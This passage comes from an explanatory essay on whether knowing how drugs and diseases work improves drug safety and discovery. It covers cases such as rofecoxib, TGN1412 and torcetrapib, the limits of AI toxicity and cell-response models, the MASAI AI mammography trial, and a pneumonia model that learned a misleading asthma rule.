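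This is the group's own account of its prediction, but the dates support it. The group published its celecoxib results in January 1999, and the FDA approved rofecoxib that May. According to Grosser and colleagues, the studies behind the approvals were too small and too short to rule out the danger. Most had hundreds of participants and lasted less than six months.

Merck then ran a much larger trial, VIGOR, comparing a high dose of rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of these drugs, reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage, as the theory predicted. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Some researchers suggested that rofecoxib was harmless and that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does.

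That explanation was possible in principle, but to account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of every five heart attacks. Suppose it prevented a third, a generous estimate for a drug like aspirin, and rofecoxib had no effect. The 24 heart attacks would then split this unevenly in only about one in 75 trials. Grosser and colleagues also thought the gap was bigger than an aspirin-like effect would produce.

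A trial with a placebo group settled the matter, although Merck had designed it to test whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. That is about one extra event for every 140 people who take rofecoxib for a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then, doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to Kravitz (2006) in *Author's Reply*.

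Here, knowing the mechanism gave more than five years' warning. The warning was a good reason to start a large trial of heart risks at once, even though it didn't prove that patients would be harmed. Merck could have run that trial before selling the drug so widely. However, the explanation about naproxen also relied on a mechanism, and it helped people dismiss the best evidence they had.

Scientists still disagree about exactly how anti-inflammatory painkillers harm the heart. Mitchell and Kirkby (2018), in *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, call this perhaps the most important and controversial open question in their field. Many people first thought that only the newer drugs, such as celecoxib, were dangerous, but later studies found that ibuprofen and naproxen carry at least as much risk as celecoxib. Meanwhile, worries about the newer drugs had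 led doctors to prescribe older painkillers, which are harder on the stomach, or opioids, which can be addictive.

### TGN1412 and fialuridine

In March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave six healthy volunteers the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had tolerated doses about 500 times higher, but within hours all six volunteers had a severe immune reaction and their organs began to fail. They survived after intensive care.

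The developers knew that the antibody targeted CD28, a protein on the surface of immune cells called T cells, and that it would activate those cells. They didn't know that monkeys were a poor guide. Scientists later found that the T cells behind the reaction in people carry CD28, while the equivalent cells in the monkeys don't. Howick and Aronson warn of a general problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the "extrapolator's circle". To know whether an animal resembles us in the ways that matter, we need to know what the drug does in people, which is what we hoped to learn from the animal.

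Still, the developers could have made better use of what they knew. An expert group appointed by the British government concluded that the first dose was high enough to occupy most of the volunteers' CD28. If the developers had worked out the smallest dose likely to have any effect on human cells, they would have started much lower. The researchers also dosed the volunteers only a few minutes apart. Waiting to see how the first one reacted was a simpler precaution that required no knowledge of the mechanism, and it would have limited the harm to one person instead of six.

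Fialuridine caused its damage more slowly. In 1993, the US National Institutes of Health tested it in 15 people with hepatitis B. The drug resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, and researchers hoped the virus would build it into its own DNA and stop multiplying. After about two months, patients' livers began to fail. Five died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants.

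The drug had also got into the DNA of patients' mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. In 2006, researchers found that human mitochondria have a transporter that lets fialuridine in and that mouse and rat mitochondria don't, which helps explain why animal tests had missed the danger. Doctors had some warning in 1993, because they already knew that AZT, an HIV drug of the same family, could damage the mitochondria in muscle, but nobody knew about the transporter. A test of several weeks on human cells might have revealed the problem even without that knowledge.

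### The heart channel and thalidomide

Scientists sometimes work out how a drug causes harm only after it has hurt people, but in time to protect others. Terfenadine, sold in the US as Seldane, was a popular hay fever tablet. The liver normally broke down nearly all of it before it could reach the heart, but in patients who also took a medicine that blocked the enzyme responsible, it could cause a fatal irregular heartbeat. Doctors discovered this from patients who had fallen ill.

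In the 1990s, researchers found out why the hay fever drug terfenadine could endanger the heart. It blocks hERG, a channel that lets potassium out of heart muscle cells and helps the heart reset after each beat. Many unrelated drugs turned out to block it too. Since 2005, international guidelines have asked companies to test new drugs for this effect. Terfenadine's maker replaced it with fexofenadine, which the liver makes from terfenadine and which relieves hay fever without the same danger to the heart.

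Like the tests for liver enzymes, the hERG test works even on a drug whose benefits nobody can explain, but it does raise false alarms. The heart drug verapamil blocks hERG but rarely causes this kind of irregular heartbeat, because it also blocks a calcium channel and the two effects largely offset each other. A company that rejected every hERG blocker would have rejected a useful medicine. Knowing more about how a drug works helps show when a bad test result matters less than it seems.

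Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative. More than 10,000 babies were born with damaged limbs or other defects after their mothers took it in early pregnancy, before doctors made the connection in 1961. Nobody knew what the drug bound to until 2010, when Japanese researchers identified cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Thalidomide changes which proteins cereblon marks. In 2018, other teams found that these include SALL4, which an embryo needs to form its limbs. Slight differences between rodent and human cereblon also helped explain why the drug had seemed safe in mice and rats.

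Doctors began using thalidomide again before they had this explanation. They found that it helps people with a complication of leprosy and people with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and they prescribed it under strict rules to prevent pregnancy. To write those rules, people only had to know that thalidomide harms embryos. A related myeloma drug, lenalidomide, also went on sale before 2010. The explanation has been more useful for designing new drugs. Chemists now make molecules that use cereblon to destroy particular proteins that cause disease, and they can check early on whether a molecule also destroys SALL4.

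### Torcetrapib and the cholesterol theory

The case for torcetrapib was as easy to follow as the case for rofecoxib. Torcetrapib raised levels of high-density lipoprotein (HDL), the "good" cholesterol, by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood. People with low HDL have more heart disease, so the drug was expected to prevent it (Ewart, 2008, *Lessons from Torcetrapib*).

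Pfizer tested the theory in a Phase 3 trial called ILLUMINATE. Investigators randomised 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease to take either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year, patients on torcetrapib had improved greatly on the two measurements doctors trusted most, with 72% more HDL cholesterol than at the start and 25% less of the harmful low-density kind (LDL).

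Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on atorvastatin alone. A month earlier, the board monitoring the trial had seen no reason to stop it, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). That is about one extra death for every 240 people who took the drug. In a trial with 1,500 people in each group, investigators would have expected about 16 deaths with torcetrapib and 10 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If regulators had approved torcetrapib for its effect on cholesterol, doctors might have prescribed it for years.

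There were some hints of trouble. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mmHg in ILLUMINATE, and patients had more aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a separate trial of 900 people with inherited high cholesterol. Their HDL rose by 52%, but their blood pressure also rose, and scans showed no benefit to their arteries. But anyone who believed the HDL theory could expect the large improvement in cholesterol to outweigh a small rise in blood pressure.

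Researchers still disagree about what went wrong. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of dose prediction, attributes the deaths to off-target effects such as the rise in aldosterone. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that off-target effects can't fully explain what happened, because they would have had to cancel out all the expected benefit as well as cause the extra deaths. The strength of that argument depends on how much benefit researchers should have expected.

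Later drugs that block CETP offer better evidence. Dalcetrapib did not raise blood pressure, but it did not reduce deaths from heart disease either. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that evacetrapib also improved patients' cholesterol, yet 12.9% of those taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. It therefore seems that the theory of how torcetrapib would help was largely wrong, and that the molecule also did something harmful that the later drugs did not. A better understanding of HDL would have exposed the error in the theory but not the molecule's harmful effect.

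### The target and everything else

Blood samples from the ILLUMINATE trial show that a drug can have many effects besides the intended one. Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, measured 986 proteins in patients' blood before treatment and three months later. In the torcetrapib group, 200 of the proteins had changed, many of them involved in inflammation and immunity, compared with 18 in the group taking atorvastatin alone. Some of the 200 probably changed because cholesterol did, as Pfizer intended, but most had no obvious connection with cholesterol.

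When a company says it knows how a drug works, it usually means that it knows the target and why acting on the target should help. Safety depends on everything the molecule does in every organ, including what the target itself does elsewhere in the body:

| Drug | Where the harm came from | When scientists could explain it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | The intended target, outside the inflamed tissue | Partly, before approval | Two large trials |
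| TGN1412 | The intended target, activated too strongly | Afterwards | The first human doses |
| Fialuridine | Damage to mitochondria | Afterwards | A small trial |
| Terfenadine | A heart channel | Afterwards | Reports of patients who fell ill |
| Thalidomide | Cereblon; the makers had no known target | About 50 years afterwards | Reports of birth defects |
| Torcetrapib | Probably an action other than blocking CETP | Partly, afterwards | A very large trial |

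In four of the six cases, the harm came, or probably came, from something other than the intended target. In the other two, the developers had the right target but didn't know enough about what would happen when the drug reached it. Rofecoxib was the only drug whose harm scientists predicted from its mechanism before it went on sale. Knowing only a drug's target would not have helped a company avoid most of these surprises.

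These are also famous disasters, and hindsight makes the warnings look more reliable than they were. Once patients have been harmed, biologists look for a cause and often find an earlier paper that pointed to it. Nobody compiles the papers that predicted harms that never happened. Suppose scientists could have raised a plausible worry about 300 of 1,000 drugs, and 20 of the 1,000 turned out to be dangerous, 15 of them among the 300. In hindsight, scientists who understood the mechanisms would seem to have predicted three-quarters of the disasters. But only 5% of their worries would have been justified, and a regulator who banned all 300 drugs would have deprived patients of 285 safe ones.

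A worry with a 5% chance of being right is still useful to investigators if it helps them decide what to measure. In this example, a drug with no plausible worry would have a risk of only 5 in 700, so investigators would know where to look first. When nobody understands a drug, investigators have fewer clues about where to look and have to rely more on broad testing and long follow-up.

### Can software predict the harm?

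If safety depends mostly on the many other things a molecule does, perhaps an AI system could predict them without anyone understanding why they happen. Chemists can already train a model on molecules that laboratories have tested for some effect, such as blocking hERG, and use it to predict whether a molecule nobody has made yet will have that effect. With enough examples, they can do this without a theory of toxicity.

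In 2014, US government agencies held a public competition, the Tox21 Data Challenge, to predict how chemicals affect cells. They had tested about 12,000 chemicals for 12 effects, such as activating a hormone receptor, and withheld some of the results for teams to predict. A neural network from Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, won overall. Given one chemical that had an effect and one that didn't, it ranked the one with the effect as more likely to have it about 85% of the time. In 2025, researchers at the same university tested newer methods on the original data. The 2014 winner was still among the best, so they could not tell whether the field had made substantial progress on this task.

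A model like this can be useful without being very accurate. If 50 of 1,000 candidate molecules are dangerous, a model that catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also rejects 20% of the safe ones would pass 770 molecules, only 10 of them dangerous. The risk for each would fall from 5% to 1.3%. The company would lose 190 safe molecules, which hardly matters if software can generate thousands more. But a 1.3% risk of serious danger is far too high to skip human trials, and the Tox21 score measures how well a model predicts laboratory tests, not harm to patients.

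Another approach is to look for warning signs in the first few hundred people who take a drug. Williams and colleagues applied an existing risk score that uses nine blood proteins to predict heart attacks, strokes and deaths in people with heart disease. Within three months, the predicted risk had risen by 1.08 percentage points in the torcetrapib group compared with the atorvastatin group. The actual difference in cardiovascular events by the end of the trial was 1.2 points. The score detected a danger that cholesterol readings had missed, even though it didn't show what torcetrapib was doing.

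The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew that torcetrapib was harmful when they ran the analysis, and some of them worked for Pfizer or for the company that makes the protein test. They also chose a sample in which about half of the patients had later suffered a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or death. In ordinary trials, most patients have none of these. Among patients who stayed free of them, the score rose by only 0.52 points compared with the atorvastatin group, which would be harder to notice. A fair test would use the score on a new drug before anybody knew how its trial would end.

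In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (2025), Brody, Sitlani and colleagues tried to work out which of torcetrapib's 200 protein changes did the damage. They used people's genes as a natural experiment. Some people inherit variants that give them slightly more or less of a certain protein throughout their lives. If these people also tend to have higher blood pressure, the protein may be part of the cause. The team could test 95 proteins this way. This statistical method requires no AI, but a company could use it to predict a drug's harm before knowing the full mechanism.

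The forecasts were mixed. Six proteins appeared to affect blood pressure. The changes in four of them predicted the rise that the trial had found, and the changes in the other two predicted the opposite. Six coin tosses would do at least as well about a third of the time. The method also suggested a higher risk of diabetes, which the trial had not found. Still, it picked up some signs of danger, whereas earlier genetic studies of CETP alone had shown none of torcetrapib's harms, according to Brody and colleagues. Pfizer could have known everything about CETP, the drug's target, and still not have predicted the deaths.

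The FDA announced in April 2025 that it would begin replacing animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs with AI models of toxicity and tests on human cells and tissues. Animal tests can fail badly, as they did when monkeys tolerated TGN1412. But an AI model would have had trouble with TGN1412 too, because the drug activated T cells in a way that hardly any earlier medicine had, and a model can learn little about a danger missing from its data. For a drug that new, the safest plan is still to start with a very small dose in one volunteer and wait.

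## Does knowing how a disease works lead to more successful drugs?

Most drugs that fail in late trials fail because they don't help enough, although torcetrapib and TGN1412 became notorious for harming people. Deep Phenotype, in *Sources & Evidence*, cites an analysis of 640 new treatments that entered late trials between 1998 and 2008. A little over half failed, 57% of those for lack of benefit and 17% for safety problems. Better knowledge of a disease ought to help companies choose drugs that work.

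Kyunghyun Cho and others suspect that companies lose time by trying to explain a disease before they treat it. The long decline in the productivity of drug research is consistent with their view, but it doesn't show that the search for explanations was to blame, because regulators also became stricter over the same decades and new drugs had to compete with better old ones. According to Shaywitz (2026) in *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?*, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved every nine years between 1950 and about 2010. That is roughly a hundredfold fall, in a period when biologists discovered the structure of DNA and read the human genome. Jack Scannell, an analyst of drug research, called the decline Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law on the rapid growth of computing power.

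### Where new drugs came from

In 2011, David Swinney and Jason Anthony compared how productive different ways of finding drugs had been. Of the 259 drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008, they classed 75 as first in class, meaning that each worked in a way no earlier drug did. Of these, 25 were biologics (large molecules such as antibodies) and 50 were small molecules. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of the small molecules, and work on a chosen target produced 17. Companies had concentrated on targets for years, and Swinney and Anthony suggested that this might be one reason so many drugs failed.

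Starting from a target worked much better for the 164 "follower" drugs, which act in the same way as an earlier drug. Companies found 83 of them this way and 30 by phenotypic screening. This makes sense because once one drug succeeds, its rivals know which target to pursue.

Three years later, Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis did a similar count and reached the opposite result:

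| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found from a target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologics | 25, in a separate category | 34, of which 33 count as target-based |
| Drugs found without a target | 28, all called phenotypic | 33, of which 8 are called phenotypic |

Much of the disagreement is about biologics. Researchers usually make an antibody to fit a protein they have already chosen, so Eder's team counted nearly all biologics as target-based. If we do the same with Swinney and Anthony's figures, target-based drugs lead 42 to 28. The extra five years matter too. Even without biologics, Eder's team traced 45 small molecules to a target and 32 to other methods.

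Drugs take so long to develop that approvals reflect the methods of an earlier generation. Eder's team found a median of 22 years between the first publication about a drug's target or chemistry and its approval. Of the 33 drugs found without a target, 29 originated before 1985, when scientists were only starting to get the tools to work on one protein at a time. Swinney and Anthony had considered whether such a delay affected their results and saw no strong sign of it in their ten years of approvals, according to *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?*, a set of Italian course slides that reproduces parts of their paper. Eder's team studied a longer period but found no statistically significant trend towards either method.

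The teams also defined "phenotypic screening" differently. Eder's team used the term only for testing large numbers of compounds, mostly chosen at random. Another 25 drugs came from substances already known to have some effect. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is based on cytisine, a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. So the older successes provide little evidence for or against testing thousands of compounds on diseased cells, as Recursion did to find REC-994.

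Some drugs don't fit either category well. Nitisinone began as a weedkiller, and Eder's team counted it among the drugs found without a target. But scientists thought of using it for a rare inherited disease only after studying its toxicity and working out how it acts. Ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, began as a target-based project, but chemists then noticed that it worked in animals for some other reason. A drug can also lead to an explanation, as when sirolimus, which suppresses the immune system, helped biologists discover a pathway that controls cell growth.

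A bigger problem is that neither study counted failures. Getting 17 drugs from 1,000 target-based projects would be a worse success rate than 28 from 500 other projects, but a better one than 28 from 2,000. Nobody knows the real numbers of projects, so comparing how many drugs each method produced can't show which works better.

### Clozapine and other unexplained drugs

Eder's team considered the mechanism unclear or unknown for nine of their 113 drugs (about 8%). Swinney and Anthony list both the target and the mechanism as unknown for eight of the 50 small molecules, including three epilepsy drugs. Companies therefore do succeed with new drugs they can't explain, but not often.

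Drugs found through phenotypic screening may matter most where scientists understand the disease least. Swinney and Anthony counted seven first-in-class drugs for the brain and nervous system that came from phenotypic screening and one that came from target-based discovery. For cancer, they counted three from phenotypic screening and five from target-based discovery.

Clozapine is the only drug approved specifically for schizophrenia that has resisted other treatment. It binds to receptors for dopamine, serotonin, histamine and several other chemical messengers. After more than fifty years of research, scientists still disagree about why it helps. Shaywitz suggests that it may work through this broad pattern of small effects rather than any single one. If so, a company that tested compounds against one receptor and kept only the strongest would probably have rejected clozapine. Scannell calls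 such drugs "magic shotguns", in contrast to the "magic bullets" that chemists usually try to design.

An explanation can lead to useful drugs even if it is incomplete. Researchers developed cancer drugs against VEGF, a protein that helps blood vessels grow, on the theory that a tumour without new vessels would starve. The drugs proved useful, but later work suggested that they may also make a tumour's tangled vessels more normal for a while, which helps chemotherapy reach the tumour.

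### Why a good test matters more than a big one

Scannell is especially interested in the predictive validity of companies' tests, meaning how well they rank drugs in the order that patients would if they could try them all. In a 2022 commentary quoted by Nintil, Scannell and colleagues compare two approaches to finding antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds on living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against chosen targets but were less productive.

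Some simple statistics show how this can happen. Suppose that the benefits of possible drugs follow a bell curve, and that a company picks whichever compound gets the highest score in its test. On average, the benefit of that compound will be ρ × *m*. Here ρ is the correlation between test scores and benefit to patients, and *m* is how far the top score is likely to be above the average, in standard deviations. Testing more compounds raises *m*, but very slowly. It is about 2.9 for 300 compounds and 5.3 for ten million. With invented correlations, the results look like this:

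| Test | Correlation with benefit (ρ) | Compounds tested | Expected benefit of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected animals | 0.6 | 300 | 1.7 |
| A bacterial target | 0.3 | 10 million | 1.6 |
| A slightly better target test | 0.4 | 10 million | 2.1 |

The small test in animals beats the enormous target test because its scores better predict what will help patients. Scannell also says that a small improvement in a test makes a large difference, and the formula supports this. For a company that can test only 300 compounds, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 helps about as much as testing 10,000 compounds instead.

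This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the test. An infected mouse is close to a black box, but a compound can save it only by getting into the blood, reaching the bacteria and killing them without killing the mouse. A test on a single bacterial protein is much easier to understand but checks almost none of this. So people who want to do without mechanisms are right that an opaque test can be better than a transparent one, though that doesn't mean every opaque test is good enough.

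A company also needs a reason to believe that its test predicts well. If a disease already has several drugs, the company can check whether the test would have picked them out. For a disease without good drugs, the company has little to check against, and the best reason to trust the test may be that it reproduces what goes wrong in patients. Judging that requires knowing at least part of what goes wrong.

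Mice don't normally get Alzheimer's disease, for example, so scientists alter their genes to produce something similar. According to Deep Phenotype, the two most widely used kinds of these mice reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes that occur in human patients. A company could test millions of compounds on such mice, or train an AI model on the results, and still be looking for a treatment for the mouse condition rather than for Alzheimer's.

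Scannell blames incentives for the shortage of good tests. Academics get little credit for the slow work of checking whether a type of mouse responds to drugs as people do. A company that pays for this work may help its competitors, who can use the same type of mouse.

### Evidence from human genetics

The kind of natural experiment that Brody and colleagues used to look for torcetrapib's harms can also help researchers check a target before anyone designs a drug. If people who inherit lower levels of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein might prevent the disease.

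In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) studied 29,476 pairs, each made up of a drug target and a disease, that companies had worked on since 2000. About 7% of the pairs had genetic support, meaning that scientists had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from Phase 1 to the market, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from rare diseases caused by a single gene. If about 10% of all pairs succeed, a ratio of 2.6 means that roughly 23% succeed with genetic support and 9% without it. This is a large improvement, but more than three-quarters of the supported pairs would still fail.

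As one would expect, genetic support helps more in Phase 2, when companies often find out that a drug doesn't work, than in Phase 1, which is mainly about safety and dose. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *ct-validation* and found that support made a programme 59% more likely to get through Phase 2, but only 8% more likely to get through Phase 1.

But the overall advantage depends on the data. Kostiuk and colleagues, who work for the biotech company Gero, got 2.6 again with the data Minikel's team had used. With genetic evidence from several public databases and trial data from a single, carefully curated public source, they got 2.9. When they pooled trial data from several public sources instead, the figure fell to 1.5. The pooled records were less precise and showed a much higher success rate, 36% instead of 14%, which limits how large the ratio can be. If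 36% of unsupported programmes succeed, even supported programmes that never failed would do only 2.8 times as well.

Another worry is that scientists found most of the genetic links after companies had started work on the drugs. A successful drug might encourage people to study the gene for its target, which would make genetics look more useful than it was. King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested for this in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* and found that older genetic evidence did predict later approvals for diseases caused by a single gene.

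These results are good evidence that knowing a cause of the disease helps, but a genetic link is much less than a full explanation. It may show that a gene matters without showing what its protein does or in which organ. Minikel and colleagues didn't consider whether a drug should increase or reduce the protein's activity, because most of their sources didn't record this. A defender of black-box models could accept all these findings and simply give the genetic data to the model.

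Most successful drugs have also lacked this support, at least by older counts. In 2015, a team led by Nelson found direct genetic evidence for 8.2% of the mechanisms of approved drugs, compared with 2.0% for drugs in development that had not yet reached human trials. Deep Phenotype cites a later study that found genetic support for about two-thirds of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021. Genetic knowledge grew greatly between the two studies, but a difference this large probably also reflects different definitions of support.

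A gene linked to a disease is not necessarily a good drug target. By 2020, large statistical studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, but only one target of a marketed drug had genetic support from those studies alone. The genes behind rare inherited forms of diabetes were a better guide. Minikel's team counted 19 of them, and companies already sold drugs that act on four of the corresponding targets.

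### AstraZeneca's improvement

AstraZeneca, a large British-Swedish drug company, reviewed its failures after a bad record from 2005 to 2010. Bio-IT World's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014) describes the findings. In 40% of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, the team had lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Where teams reported a known genetic link, only 27% of Phase 2 trials had failed, whereas about two-thirds of drugs usually fail at that stage. The 27% figure may be too low, since some of the trials could still have been running.

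In 2011, AstraZeneca began to judge every project on whether it had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Its success rate from choosing a candidate drug to completing Phase 3 then rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. People who think mechanisms matter often cite these figures. According to Deep Phenotype, the company's researchers said the main remaining cause of failure was a wrong theory of the disease.

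But AstraZeneca was also changing how it modelled doses, selected patients and assessed safety, as *Six decades of evidence* (2026), an article about why drugs fail, points out. Safety problems had caused more than half of its project closures in the earlier period, so better safety testing might explain much of the improvement. The company had also started from a success rate below the industry average, and results tend to improve after an unusually bad run anyway. Employees who held shares in the company wrote the report of its progress.

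AstraZeneca may also have chosen easier projects. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) noted that the results covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug. A company can raise its success rate by working on targets others have already shown to be useful, without understanding them any better itself. The industry seems to be doing something similar. Deep Phenotype cites a 2025 analysis in which about a quarter of all drug-target pairs involved just 37 targets. Companies added about 100 new targets a year before the pandemic, but only 30 in 2024.

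Requiring strong evidence for every target would reduce a company's failures, but it would be bad for patients whose diseases have no established target. A company with that rule might never have developed clozapine. Cheap early tests would let companies take more chances on poorly understood drugs, because they could abandon the bad ones before paying for large trials.

### Can AI predict how cells will respond?

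Greka hopes AI will remove the need to choose between slow research and blind searching. If a model could predict how any human cell would respond to a mutation or a drug, scientists could test thousands of targets on a computer, and perhaps see whether a drug would poison other organs. Greka thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of good data. Two laboratories can follow the same instructions and still get different results.

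Researchers test models that predict the effects of switching off genes by comparing them with simple rules. One rule predicts that nothing will change, which can look accurate because switching off one gene often has little effect on most of the others. Another rule, for two genes switched off at once, adds together the effects of switching off each alone. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with simple rules like these, and none of the models did better.

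Newer models have learnt from much more data. In 2026, Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug company, released data from 25.6 million cells in which its scientists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time, and used the data to train a model called X-Cell. Deep Phenotype says X-Cell could make predictions for immune cells taken directly from people, a type it had not seen in training. That is a harder and more useful test than predicting new results for a familiar cell type.

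The data still cover a small part of human biology. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes, and one atlas lists 475 cell types. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take about nine million experiments, even without testing different doses or combinations. So far, scientists have tested roughly 10,000 changes in fewer than a hundred kinds of cell, mostly ones that grow easily in the lab. AlphaFold's developers had an easier problem in this respect, because proteins fold according to the same physics in every species, so a model can learn about human proteins from bacterial ones.

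A model that perfectly predicted how cells respond to drugs would also be only as useful as tests on real cells. Recursion's software picked REC-994 because it made diseased cells look healthy, but patients didn't get better. Suppose an AI model's predictions correlate at 0.9 with the results of a cell test, and those results correlate at 0.3 with benefit to patients. If the model's errors are random, its predictions correlate at only 0.27 with benefit (0.9 × 0.3). By the same formula, the top-scoring compound out of a billion simulated ones would have an expected benefit of about 1.6, slightly less than the top-scoring compound out of 300 in the animal test.

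Scannell warns that an AI model trained on the results of poor tests will only produce wrong answers faster. According to Shaywitz, Scannell fears that some AI companies will choose a poor test because it is easy to automate, but is more hopeful about companies that are using AI to develop better tests.

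## Should doctors rely on diagnostic AI that cannot explain itself?

An AI system that reads scans or predicts which patients will die gives a new output for each patient. If nobody can follow how the system reached an output, the doctor still has to decide whether to act on it. The best evidence that doctors can safely act on such outputs comes from breast screening in Sweden.

### A trial of more than 100,000 women

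Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. From April 2021 to December 2022, the MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

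*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the trial's three reports. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Software that increases detection could still cause radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, so the main test was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and which appear before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

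*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women in total. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial, MASAI, was a non-inferiority trial designed to rule out AI being more than 20% worse, which it narrowly did. Investigators would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of 12%.

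Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers that came to light, 80.5% instead of 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms. This difference is less likely to be due to chance, but the measure counts overdiagnosis as a success, which means finding cancers that grow so slowly they would never have harmed the woman. Radiologists found about 74 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is probably real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reassuring, but Sánchez notes that none of the three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

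Screening programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These studies weren't randomised, so they are weaker evidence than MASAI, but they make it less likely that MASAI's result was peculiar to Sweden.

Hospitals may also end up with different software from the version in the trial. When researchers compared the trial version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Updates need to be checked, even though this one seems to have been an improvement.

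MASAI is good evidence for using an unexplained tool for one job. The radiologists didn't need to know how the software reached its score, because they could examine the same image themselves. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most with tasks like this, where a doctor can easily check the output. Some systems work without that check. In a trial with 900 people, one for diabetic eye disease caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, with no specialist reviewing its decisions.

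### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the US tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but the team also tried a less accurate program that expressed what it had learnt as rules. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, one of these rules was that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

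The rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

The team assumed that the neural network had learnt the same thing. They knew how to correct it for asthma, but they worried about similar mistakes they couldn't see. If pregnant women had also got extra care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each item in a patient's record. It had learnt the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it.

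Ordinary validation would not have caught this fault. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same extra care, so a model that rated asthma as low-risk would have scored better. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) makes this point about asthma and several similar patterns.

A randomised trial could have caught the model's error about asthma patients, but only after some had come to harm, and perhaps not even then. Suppose hospitals used the model for 5,000 patients, 250 of them with asthma. Deaths among the asthma patients rise from 10 to 35 because the hospitals send many of them home, while better decisions prevent 30 deaths among the other 4,750. The trial would show five fewer deaths overall, and the model would pass. Investigators could look at asthma patients separately, but they would need a reason to pick asthma from the 46 items in each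 patient's record.

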